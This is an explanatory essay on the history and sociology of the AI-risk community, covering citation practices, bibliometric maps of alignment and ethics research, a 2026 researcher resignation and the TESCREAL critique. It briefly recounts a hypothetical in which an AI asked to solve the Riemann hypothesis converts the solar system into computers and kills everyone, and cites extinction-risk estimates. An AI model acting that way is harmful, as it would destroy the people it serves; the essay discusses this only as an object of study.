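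### "No existing major works to cite"

Yudkowsky explained near the start of the draft that he had cited no major works on the risk of a global catastrophe caused by AI because "there are no existing major works to cite (as of January 2006)". He was complaining mainly about the technical literature. A search had turned up mostly short, non-technical papers with no references in common except Asimov's laws of robotics. In a footnote he made an exception for Russell and Norvig's textbook.

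If he described those papers correctly, they shared almost no references, and nobody had yet connected them into a literature. That is a fair reason for not finding them useful, but it doesn't excuse leaving out relevant work he knew about. The draft cites two of Bostrom's papers but not "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (2003), which is about this same danger, though perhaps it wasn't a major work, since it was only six pages long.

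The draft's treatment of Hibbard is harder to judge. It cites his 2001 article "Super-Intelligent Machines", as an example of technical failure, and a 2004 talk, but not his 2002 book, also called *Super-Intelligent Machines*. Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means, with one particular algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. Yudkowsky was entitled to think Hibbard wrong, but a reader relying on the draft would have wrongly concluded that nobody else had written at length about the values of superintelligent machines.

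Muehlhauser was blunter in his 2012 history. He called *Creating Friendly AI* brilliant but also frustrating, partly because it invented terms where standard ones existed and "hardly cited any of the relevant works". He then named 34 that it could have cited, dating from 1952 to 2001. They fall into three groups of similar size:

- About a dozen deal with machines that improve themselves or surpass people. These include three papers by Good, Cade's book on machines taking over governments, Evans's bestseller, and an interview with the computer scientist Edward Fredkin.
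- Eleven deal with machine ethics or robot safety, usually for machines no cleverer than their makers. Versenyi's article on moral robots is one, and several others discuss Asimov's laws.
- The remaining eleven are mostly general AI, psychology and moral philosophy, such as textbooks on reinforcement learning and evolutionary psychology.

Even the first group is weaker than it looks. Two of its entries are Schmidhuber's technical papers on programs that learn how to learn. Another, by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, describes von Neumann's idea of machines that build machines and adds that a learning machine could build better-adapted ones. Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book barely touches on danger. When an imaginary reader asks whether we are risking human survival to expand our minds, Kurzweil answers, "Yeah, basically." Of the whole dozen, only Good's 1982 paper is mainly about how to design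 an ethical machine.

So there was plenty of relevant reading, as Muehlhauser said, though Yudkowsky was nearly right about major works on his exact subject. Muehlhauser himself credited the book with tackling several problems that the machine-ethics writers had not addressed, including radical self-improvement, extinction and wireheading. Those writers could still have helped with the details. In 1994, for example, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni proposed that programmers tell a software agent which conditions it must not disturb and which it must restore when it finishes. Their proposal addresses a problem close to that of side effects, which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" popularized in 2016.

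### The turn to academic publishing

For its first ten years the institute had little interest in journals. From 2005 to 2007 Yudkowsky worked with three younger researchers on self-reference and decision-making in AI, and they published almost none of it, partly for fear of helping others build AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. He also distrusted what academic attention would bring. In the 2006 draft he predicted that if the Gates Foundation put $10 million into Friendly AI, thousands of scientists would rewrite their grant applications to seem relevant without caring about the problem. (Musk gave the same sum for AI-safety research nine years later.)

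The visiting fellows and new staff wrote several working papers between 2009 and 2011. Muehlhauser then became executive director and introduced a donor database, better accounts and a goal of publishing in peer-reviewed venues. In March 2012 he reported that the institute had more peer-reviewed papers forthcoming that year than it had published from 2001 to 2011. The earlier total was low, and he was describing his own reforms.

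The new papers cited different works. Muehlhauser and Salamon's 2012 chapter on the intelligence explosion opens by citing a long string of earlier discussions. The first twelve are two works by Turing, four by Good, one each by von Neumann, Minsky, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff and Vinge, then Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and a history of AI by Nils Nilsson. Ten of the twelve appeared between 1950 and 1993, so Yudkowsky could have cited them in 2001, but the reference list for *Creating Friendly AI* includes none of them. The 2006 and 2010 lists each include two, Good's 1965 paper and Vinge's essay.

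The institute therefore began citing the other eight only when its staff started writing for academics and had research assistants looking for forerunners. Citing them in the chapter is no evidence that they had shaped the institute's thinking. Listing them after "others have discussed these questions previously" showed sceptical readers that the subject was older than the institute, which was useful to an organisation with little academic standing.

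*Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AI, had the longest list of references. Kaj Sotala, who had been a researcher at the institute, wrote it with Muehlhauser and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. They first posted a draft on LessWrong, where many readers commented. According to the LessWrong notice for the finished report, it had more than 250 references, about seven times as many as Yudkowsky's 2006 draft. One reader was glad to see that it discussed Mark Waser, a critic of Omohundro.

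The institute publicly released the survey as a report in 2013. The journal version, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2014), reached the publisher on 15 April 2014 and came out in *Physica Scripta*, a physics journal, on 19 December, more than a year after the report.

### "Singularity Hypotheses"

Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter appeared in *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012), a Springer volume edited by one computer scientist and three philosophers. Its 20 chapters fall into four groups, which cover whether superintelligence is coming, its dangers, enhanced humans, and reasons for doubt. Most usefully, 17 of the chapters are followed by at least one short reply, and four of those have two.

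Some of the pairings brought together people who had written for separate audiences. Colin Allen, a philosopher who helped found machine ethics, replied to Yudkowsky's chapter on Friendly AI and, with Wendell Wallach, to Omohundro's. Allen had co-written one of the 34 works on Muehlhauser's list. The AAAI panel's sceptical 2009 report appears in full, followed by a reply from Vinge. Yudkowsky replied to a chapter arguing that progress would slow down.

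Hanson replied to Muehlhauser and Salamon that their worries had little to do with machines in particular, since faster change increases conflict between any generation and the next. This was a real challenge to their argument, and anyone who looked up their chapter would find it a page later, whereas on a blog it might have been far down in the comments.

The volume was less independent than readers might expect from an academic publisher. The institute's staff wrote three of the chapters. David Pearce, who had started the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, wrote another and co-wrote the introduction. Not all of the material was new, either. In his chapter's references, Yudkowsky still lists Schmidhuber's paper on self-rewriting programs as "forthcoming", as he did in 2006, although it had come out in 2007.

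The introduction also quotes Turing's 1951 prediction that machines would take control, including the mention of Butler's *Erewhon* that Muehlhauser had cut from his timeline the same year.

### What a citation index misses

People who wrote on mailing lists and blogs got readers and criticism within hours, needed no degree, and could discuss subjects no journal would publish. The criticism sometimes led to corrections. Yudkowsky's 2010 paper "Timeless Decision Theory" is about how to choose when other people can predict your choice. Muehlhauser's history at first described it as a summary of results from LessWrong discussions. A reader pointed out that the results were Yudkowsky's own, and that the discussions had mainly produced a different family of theories. Muehlhauser corrected the passage and linked to the newer results, which existed only as posts.

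Writers lost credit for ideas they had discussed early. Muehlhauser noted that people had discussed "Oracle AI", a machine that only answers questions, on the extropian and SL4 lists long before Stuart Armstrong and colleagues published a paper on it in 2012. People had also discussed "Nanny AI", a machine meant to delay the Singularity until people understand it better, long before Goertzel wrote it up that same year. A historian who relied on journals would date both ideas about ten years too late. Old posts could also vanish. One of Muehlhauser's readers asked why Yudkowsky's early essays survived only in a web archive and not on the institute's own site.

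A citation index counts the references in the publications it covers, so it can miss a post because nobody cited it or because the index has no record of it, and both happened here. An index that covered only established journals and university presses would have included three of the 11 community works cited in the institute's 2010 paper: *Global Catastrophic Risks* and Yudkowsky's two chapters in it. The other eight were conference papers, reports, an unpublished manuscript, an article awaiting publication, and pieces in small journals and collections.

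The 2010 list contains no blog posts, although Yudkowsky had just spent more than two years writing the Sequences. The 2006 bibliography includes none of Yudkowsky's own work, not even *Creating Friendly AI*, where he had worked out many of the chapter's ideas. When the community's writers addressed outsiders, they did not cite their own informal work, so even a better citation index could not have captured it.

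In the acknowledgements, Yudkowsky thanked 13 people for comments on the 2006 draft, including Hanson, Goertzel and several regulars from the mailing lists. Of the 13, only Bostrom and Hibbard appear in the bibliography as authors.

Some ideas circulated without a citation. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky mentions a sceptic's scenario in which an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing equipment and kills everyone. He treats it as a familiar objection and doesn't mention Minsky. Bostrom's similar example, the solar-system calculator, appeared nine months later in a paper that cites a draft of Yudkowsky's book on another point. Bostrom may have taken the example from the draft, from Minsky or from conversation on the lists, but the references don't show which.

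## What do studies of publication networks show?

Since 2020, several research groups have used software to map the literature on AI safety, some covering thousands of works. Most of their data begin in 2015 or later, so the maps are much better evidence of what the field became than of how Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the extropians started it.

### Five clusters of alignment research

In *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues analysed 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv, a website where scientists share papers, often before peer review. They wanted to see whether the field would divide into subfields without anyone naming them beforehand.

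They used a language model to turn each work's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers. For forum posts without an abstract, they used the opening paragraphs instead. Works on similar subjects get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorted the works into clusters. It starts with a few trial centres, assigns each work to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its works, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing.

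Suppose four works have the values 1, 2, 9 and 10, and the trial centres are at 1 and 2. At first only the work at 1 belongs to the first centre. The other three belong to the second, which moves to their average, 7. The work at 2 is now closer to the first centre, so it switches. The centres settle at 1.5 and 9.5, with two works each.

Kirchner and colleagues chose to have five clusters, and named them after looking at who wrote most in each.

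| Cluster | Subject | Works | Most prolific author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning | 567 | Sergey Levine (55) |
| Alignment foundations | Basic concepts and mathematical theory | 988 | Stuart Armstrong (154) |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | Jacob Steinhardt (20) |
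| AI governance | The politics, economics and ethics of the move to advanced AI | 383 | Daniel Kokotajlo (21) |
| Value alignment | Finding out what people want and stopping AI from acting against it | 670 | Stuart Armstrong (54) |

The sizes add up to 3,201, more than the 2,845 works in the analysis, so they are best read as rough proportions. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledged that the number five was partly a matter of judgement.

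Output grew from fewer than 20 works a year to more than 400 between 2017 and 2022. Part of this increase came from the opening of the Alignment Forum in 2018. The number of arXiv papers seemed to fall sharply after 2019, which made the researchers suspect that they had missed recent work. They trained a program to tell alignment papers from other papers that alignment researchers cite. Given one of each, it scored the alignment paper higher about 75 percent of the time. They then ran it on arXiv's AI section and added 4,621 papers, over six times their original number. With these included, the count rose steeply instead of falling. The field was certainly growing, but the exact rate is uncertain.

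The oldest works on the map are mostly in the foundations cluster, which Kirchner and colleagues call the historical origin of alignment research. This fits the mathematical emphasis of MIRI's 2014 agenda, but the map includes little from before then. The Alignment Forum replaced a site for MIRI's mathematical problems, so its earliest contributors were probably people who worked on those problems. Three authors (Armstrong, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski) have 343 author credits in a cluster of 988 works. The researchers collected more than 28,000 LessWrong posts but used them only for comparison. The study is decent evidence that theory came before experiments in the community's technical research, but it can't show that the community began with theory.

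*A genealogy of AI safety*, a forum post based on a list of 323 events up to June 2026, reports a similar shift. Foundations and strategy fell from 67 percent of events in 2005–2013 to 6 percent in 2024–2026. The first figure is only six of nine events, and the list dates the founding of the Singularity Institute to 2005 instead of 2000.

### Homophily among five people

Other researchers have looked at who writes papers with whom. They often measure homophily, the share of links in a network that join members of the same group.

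Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe work on AI safety, while Dev and Ella work on AI ethics, which deals with problems such as biased software and invasions of privacy. Ana, Ben and Chloe have each written papers with the other two. Dev has written one with Ella and another with Chloe. Four of these five links are within a group, so homophily is 80 percent.

Each group's figure is lower than the overall figure. Three of the four links involving a safety researcher stay within safety (75 percent), and one of the two involving an ethics researcher stays within ethics (50 percent). The link between Chloe and Dev is counted as a cross-group link for both groups, but only once in the total.

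A researcher can test whether 80 percent is unusually high by keeping the links fixed and assigning the labels at random. There are ten ways to choose which two of the five people work on ethics. Homophily averages 40 percent across the ten, and only the real arrangement reaches 80 percent. Random labeling would therefore produce a division this strong one time in ten, so this network is too small to rule out chance.

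### The gap between safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, ran this kind of test on a much larger network. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. When they tried this on papers they had labelled by hand, keywords alone matched far too many irrelevant papers, so they used a language model to discard papers that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

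The study labelled a paper "safety" if all its matching keywords came from the safety list, "ethics" if they all came from the ethics list, and "mixed" otherwise. It labelled authors the same way, using all of each author's papers. The network included only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

Homophily was 83.1 percent overall, 73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics. Roytburg and Miller compared these figures with 1,000 networks with shuffled labels, and with 1,000 others in which everyone kept the same number of co-authors but the co-authors changed. The randomized networks were almost never as strongly divided.

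Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they counted mixed authors, who made up just over half the network, when calculating the 83.1 percent. The three percentages fit together exactly if the calculation had only two groups. For every 100 links between safety and ethics, there would be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1 percent, would be within a group. They must therefore have either assigned each mixed author to one side or left mixed authors out. If they left them out, the figure describes fewer than half the authors and omits the people most likely to work with both groups.

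Even then, the gap would be large. The network had 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors. If they had chosen co-authors without regard to subject, homophily would have been about 51 percent.

People usually write papers with others who share their subject, so any two topics, such as computer vision and translation, would probably show high homophily too. Shuffling the labels can rule out chance, but showing that safety and ethics are further apart than two ordinary specialities would require measuring other pairs of topics in the same way.

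### Do a few people hold the two groups together?

In the five-person example, the shortest route from Ana to Ella goes through Chloe and Dev. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest routes between safety and ethics authors, and found that 88.1 percent went through the best-connected 5 percent of authors. The top 1 percent, about 46 people, were on 58 percent of the routes. Their abstract gives the 88.1 percent figure for 5 percent of papers, but their results table is about authors. They concluded that contact between the groups depends on a handful of people.

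Most routes between the safety and ethics groups pass through a small share of researchers, but this has little to do with the division between the groups. People with many co-authors lie on most of the routes in almost any network. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels, 86.4 percent of the routes between the groups still passed through the top 5 percent of researchers, and 52.9 percent passed through the top 1 percent. With the real labels, those shares are only about two and five percentage points higher, respectively.

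Their results on distance are also mixed. The table shows the share of pairs connected within a given number of co-authorship links.

| Pair | Within 3 links | Within 5 links | Within 7 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two safety authors | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Two ethics authors | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One of each | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

If the labels were shuffled, 21.5 percent of safety–ethics pairs would be within five links of each other, so the two groups are further apart than chance would make them. Yet an ethics author is slightly more likely to be within five links of a safety author than of another ethics author, so the ethics researchers look more like scattered teams than a closed group.

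Roytburg and Miller suggest that two complaints help explain the gap. Many ethics researchers think that talk of future catastrophe draws money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Some engineers think that demands for justice are too vague to turn into changes to a program. But a co-authorship network can't show whether these complaints keep people apart. Separate conferences and university departments might be enough to explain the gap.

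This study's "safety" group is also much broader than the AI-risk community. Its keywords include "existential risk" and "corrigibility", but also "testing", "validation" and "explainability", so many of the group's authors may never have read Bostrom or LessWrong. In the version Roytburg and Miller published in 2026, the number of papers per year on both subjects rises from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. Most of these authors were therefore writing long after the community's founding texts appeared.

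### Similar subjects, different authors

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared what AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. Their 1,770 ethics papers were all those published at the AIES and FAccT conferences since 2018. No comparable conference existed for safety alone, so they gathered 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review and from the publications of 35 organisations and some individual researchers.

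Words such as "injustice" and "disparity" were typical of the ethics papers, and "catastrophic" and "backdoor" of the safety papers. The ethics researchers often consulted the people a system would affect, but safety researchers almost never did.

One of the two researchers also read all 3,550 titles and abstracts and sorted them by the risks and remedies they discussed. Ethics and safety researchers both worried about systems nobody could explain, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and deliberate misuse, but often for different reasons. Ethics researchers tended to want explanations so that someone could be held to account after a failure, while safety researchers wanted them in order to prevent the failure.

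Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then used a language model to measure how similar the safety and ethics papers were in each year. The two groups grew more similar over time, and the safety papers moved towards the ethics papers more than the reverse. They warn that part of this may come from researchers using AI to help write their papers, which makes prose more alike.

These results are consistent with the co-authorship gap, since people can work on the same problem without writing together. But if the subjects overlap this much, differences in subject matter alone probably don't explain why so few people collaborate across the two groups.

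### A network of 200 chosen papers

In 2026 a group of doctoral students in social science mapped collaboration within AI safety. They hand-picked 200 papers published from 2015 to 2025, starting with landmark papers and checking their choices against four expert reading lists. The papers had 1,815 authors from 363 institutions.

More than 95 percent of the authors were in a single connected network. Fewer than 10 percent had changed or combined affiliations, but they made up over 60 percent of the top quarter of authors when ranked by how many of the shortest paths between other authors ran through them. Many had moved between universities and companies in mid-career. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers, but elite universities were more central because they worked with a wider range of partners. The students compared the field to a trading zone, where different kinds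 of institutions exchange knowledge, money and computing power while staying independent.

They posted the results online and asked readers what was wrong with the sample. One reader thought 200 papers far too few, and pointed out that a single fellowship programme, MATS, had contributed to about 185. Such programmes often use mentors from other organisations, and fellows may list their university as their affiliation, so work done at a non-profit can make universities look more central than they are. Another reader objected that the list reflected what a few experts considered canonical, and counted about 5,000 papers that cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" alone.

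The students agreed that they should repeat the analysis with a larger set of papers. They had avoided choosing papers by keyword because they feared this would distort the picture of a field that spans several disciplines. That fear is reasonable, but a list of famous papers is likely to make a field look well connected. These papers averaged at least nine authors, and every paper links all its authors to one another.

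### Why the researchers chose co-authorship

Roytburg and Miller preferred co-authorship to citations because co-authorship shows that people worked together, whereas a citation doesn't reliably show what the citing author thought of the cited work. The doctoral students gave similar reasons and added that citations of old and new papers are hard to compare fairly in a fast-moving field, and that they were studying collaboration rather than influence.

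Co-authorship networks work well for the 2020s, when most papers have several authors, but they would reveal very little about 2000 to 2014. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, Bostrom's "Existential Risks", Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" and Chalmers's article on the Singularity each had one author. A co-authorship network of these four texts would have four points and no links, even though Bostrom's paper cites a draft of Yudkowsky's book.

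A citation network would record that link, but not the two men's exchanges on the extropian list. None of the studies in this section maps those exchanges.

### What citation data add

In December 2020, Riedel and Deibel released the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a collection of research on the safety of "transformative" AI. They tried to include every formal publication from 17 organisations since 2016, about 360 works, and added some 570 others less systematically. They recorded how often each work had been cited but not by whom, so the database alone is not enough to map a citation network. They excluded work from before 2016 from their analysis because organisations' older records were often incomplete.

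The trend in Riedel and Deibel's figures also depends on whether forum posts are counted. The organisations' technical papers fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, but with blog posts and other web pages included, the total rose from 125 to 161. Riedel and Deibel were cautious about both trends, because they had collected web pages haphazardly and a post is usually a smaller piece of work than a paper. Kirchner and colleagues later built their set of arXiv papers on this collection, so the two studies are not independent.

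In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three large publication databases over a longer period, 1985 to 2019. They reported a marked increase in safety research from 2015, with work on interpretability growing most. They counted publications but did not trace citations between them. Their searches were also very broad. The journal with the most technical safety papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, which hardly anyone in the AI-risk community would have considered part of their field.

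The best citation evidence comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which groups scientific papers into clusters by the citations between them. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, searched these clusters for technical work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (teaching a system what its goal should be). They found 42 promising clusters by keyword, then read titles and abstracts to narrow these to eight, which contain 15,197 papers.

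The most cited robustness papers were two from 2014 and 2015 on "adversarial examples", which are inputs altered to fool a program. In one, tiny changes to a picture of a school bus made an image classifier label it an ostrich. The most cited interpretability paper, from 2014, was about seeing what happens inside networks that recognise images. All three were ordinary machine-learning research. Judged by citations, much of what people now call AI safety grew out of problems in image recognition and owed little to Good or Yudkowsky.

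That conclusion depends partly on the three topics Toner and Acharya chose. In an appendix, they also described a separate cluster that seemed to be about less technical questions of AI safety and the future of AI. Since citations determine the clusters, this suggests that people writing about AI's long-term risks mostly cited a different literature from people working on robustness. A major update in August 2021 broke up all eight clusters before the brief came out, so Toner and Acharya listed the nearest replacements.

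### How the choice of papers can create or hide a divide

There is no agreed list of AI safety papers. Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory says in *How we define AI safety* that it had to write its own definition because no widely accepted standard existed. Its figure that safety makes up 2 percent of all AI research depends on that definition. Semafor reported the figure in *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024).

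Even if the studies had covered the same years, the researchers would have treated some papers very differently. An invented example is a FAccT paper about a program that advises judges on bail. Its abstract contains the terms "artificial intelligence", "interpretability" and "racial bias", but its authors were not thinking about superintelligence.

| Researchers | What they would do with the paper |
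|---|---|
| Roytburg and Miller | Call it mixed, because it matches keywords from both lists |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Call it ethics, because of the conference |
| Juric and colleagues | Call it technical AI safety, because of "interpretability" |
| Riedel and Deibel | Leave it out, because fear of transformative AI did not motivate it |
| Toner and Acharya | Count it as safety if its citations put it in an interpretability cluster |

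Keyword searches can hide a divide by grouping both sides together. Juric and colleagues' search terms for AI ethics included "machine ethics", "friendly AI", "existential risk", and "superintelligence" combined with "risk", so Yudkowsky and his critics in AI ethics would belong to the same subfield in their data.

Sorting papers by keyword can also exaggerate a divide. If one team writes about "explainability" and another about "disparate impact", Roytburg and Miller would put them on opposite sides, even if both were studying how a bank's software rejects loan applications. Co-authors tend to use the same words, so this method tends to put them on the same side. Labelling mistakes, by contrast, usually make the divide look smaller. If someone wrongly labelled Chloe as an ethics researcher in the five-person example, homophily would fall from 80 to 60 percent.

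Hand selection favours work that the selectors already know. Following citations from a starting list reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. One recent database began with about 350 safety papers and a search for others that cited at least three of them. Such a search would miss a group of researchers who cited only one another, and the resulting map would make the field look more unified than it was.

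Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out posts on sites such as LessWrong because those posts usually lack useful publication data, and Roytburg and Miller used only conference papers. These exclusions could exaggerate the divide by removing arguments between people who would never write a paper together. They could also hide the divide, because the remaining conference papers are the part of the community's work most likely to resemble other researchers' work.

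## Does the community's history count for or against its claims?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. Huamani (2026), in an Associated Press report, wrote that Coxon had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and thought the companies were not acting responsibly. Coxon said his former colleagues "earnestly believe" that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the post had over 115 million views a day later, and that Coxon had left two months before he would have received his shares in Anthropic.

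Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributed the difference in attention mainly to timing. Americans had turned against new data centres early in 2026, so Coxon's audience already distrusted the industry.

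Reporters then looked into where Coxon's views came from. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he had spent his young adulthood among London's rationalists. He said he decided on his own to resign, then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. They quickly spread his statements, as did researchers at non-profits, some of which have funders connected to effective altruism. Supporters of faster development called the resignation part of a plot to win regulations that would favour the biggest companies. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, described Coxon as a "long-time AGI doomer" who had joined the industry and timed his resignation. The Trump administration was also feuding with effective altruists, which The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* traces to a Department of Defense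 post calling for "Americanism, not Effective Altruism".

These accounts disagree about who planned what, but agree that Coxon came from the community and that its members helped him. Neither fact shows whether he was right. In Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, a sceptical columnist called the popular versions of these philosophies absurd and was troubled that so many people who fear AI hold them. The columnist added that this did not show that AI was fine.

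Coxon's post made a claim about what AI researchers believe and implied that their belief was reasonable. Some of his colleagues supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, and Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Their support is excellent evidence of what some of Anthropic's researchers believe, but much weaker evidence that AI will kill anyone, because people at one company have probably read the same arguments and discussed them with one another.

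### How a community reinforces its beliefs

In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed, then at Princeton, and four colleagues began to study how ideas about AI risk were spreading. Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who owned the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was giving large sums to the cause until the exchange collapsed that November. Ahmed and her colleagues published their study, "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. According to a summary from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, they argued that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that our effects on the far future matter enormously) had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

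They examined career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might read *Superintelligence*, join a campus group, and hear from a careers adviser that a job in AI safety would do the most good. She takes one and spends her evenings on forums where most people have made the same choice. Other members estimate when AGI will arrive, and an early date makes her work seem more urgent. If she then changed her mind, she would risk losing her job and some of her friends.

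In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed described a small canon that recruits tended to read, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Many recruits had studied computer science, mathematics or physics. They posted research on forums without peer review, and others quickly built on it because they all thought the problem was urgent.

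Money also brought in people who did not share the community's views. Some computer science professors used FTX money to take a semester off teaching and thought of it as an ordinary grant. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed told Hendrix (2024) that she also saw forum users advise one another not to mention a project's link to effective altruism. Hiding such links makes it harder for an outsider to tell whether two organisations that agree are separate.

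In 2023 Open Philanthropy held a contest with six prizes, the largest of them $50,000, for essays that might change its staff's views on AI. All the judges worked for Open Philanthropy. According to the contest rules, they put the probability of an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrived by 2070, somewhere between about 5 and 50 percent. Schukraft, who organised the contest, said he worried about groupthink and hoped the contest would be a small push against it. He expected most entries to come from people who shared the staff's worldview, and feared that the judges might miss an excellent point made in an unfamiliar style. He and his colleagues considered outside judges but decided against them. After the awards, an Open Philanthropy employee warned readers not to assume that the winning essays had moved the judges much.

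The judges' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of ten, more than one would expect from people who simply repeated a doctrine. But none of them put the risk at one in a thousand, as many AI researchers outside the community would have.

Ahmed and her colleagues did not study another field for comparison. Most disciplines also have set texts, prizes, and senior people who recruit juniors like themselves. The special issue of *First Monday* that included the study came together in a similar way. Jenna Burrell, one of its editors, told Hendrix that she had gathered papers that were struggling to find a publisher, and that the contributors reviewed one another's work. This doesn't discredit the papers, and the same standard has to apply to research posted on LessWrong. Drawing on the study, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026) notes the community's heavy reliance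 on trust and reputation, and proposes that researchers publish their materials so that outsiders can check them.

The strongest evidence that the community was not a closed circle is that outsiders came to share its worry. Dietterich, Horvitz and Selman signed the 2015 open letter six years after serving on the AAAI's sceptical panel. Geoffrey Hinton, who had spent his career on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger. He had thought general AI was decades away, but changed his mind as the systems improved, and put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. He and Bengio then signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Later lists of signatories are harder to interpret. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the American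 government to support tools for slowing development, but those companies recruit heavily from the community.

### Eugenics and the "TESCREAL" movements

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres made a more serious accusation in the same issue of *First Monday*. Torres had belonged to these movements for ten years before turning against them. Torres and Gebru call the movements "TESCREAL", for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. (Cosmism here means a hope that humanity will spread through the universe and transform itself along the way.) DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces their paper, in which they argue that the ideals behind much of the effort to build AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement.

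Gebru and Torres relied on leading figures' own writings, journalists' reports about money and connections, and histories of eugenics, according to Jaiswal's (2025) summary, *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Early eugenicists, following Francis Galton, wanted people with traits they admired to have more children and the "unfit" to be stopped from having any. From the 1990s, genetic technology made it seem possible that parents might instead improve their children within one generation. Gebru and Torres regard transhumanism as the link between the two. Julian Huxley, a biologist and a leader of Britain's Eugenics Society, wrote an essay called "Transhumanism" in 1957. Globaia, a website that outlines Gebru and Torres's paper, dates the word to that year.

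Gebru and Torres also found old attitudes in the new movements, including a preoccupation with IQ and support for Charles Murray, who has written about race and intelligence. One of the worst examples is a 1996 message to the extropian list in which Bostrom wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologised in January 2023.

The extropians' links to the Singularity Institute and FHI are well documented, as is DeepMind's connection with the institute. The link back to Huxley is much weaker. Bostrom mentioned Huxley in his 2005 history of transhumanism, but by then he had been a transhumanist for about ten years. To show that Huxley influenced the movement, a historian would need evidence that More, Bostrom or another founder had read him before forming their views. Butler fails the same test as a source for Yudkowsky.

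Torres went too far in telling Hendrix that without these ideologies "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now". Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before most extropians were born, and Russell thought the AI field had always aimed at human-level intelligence. But the movements may well have determined who first tried to build AGI and who paid for it. Torres also blames people like Yudkowsky for helping to start the race they now warn about, and the record of DeepMind's first investment supports that complaint.

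In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, Brennan replied that the grouped movements disagree about what matters most. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely. Marc Andreessen, an investor whom Torres and Gebru place in the same group, thinks delaying AI would lead to deaths it could have prevented. Brennan acknowledged that both men assume human minds are nothing special and that the future will soon become very strange, much as Republicans and Democrats both assume that citizens should choose their leaders by voting. The label is useful for pointing out such shared assumptions, but it is misleading when a critic assumes that anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs holds them all. For example, an effective altruist can fear AI without wanting to become posthuman.

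Goertzel's attack on Coxon illustrates the disagreement. Goertzel wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010, which places him under the "C" (cosmism) in TESCREAL, and he thinks the effective altruists are manipulating the press. Torres, who regards the whole group as dangerous, also called the publicity a coordinated effort. As Brennan pointed out, Torres favours a moratorium on AI research, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants.

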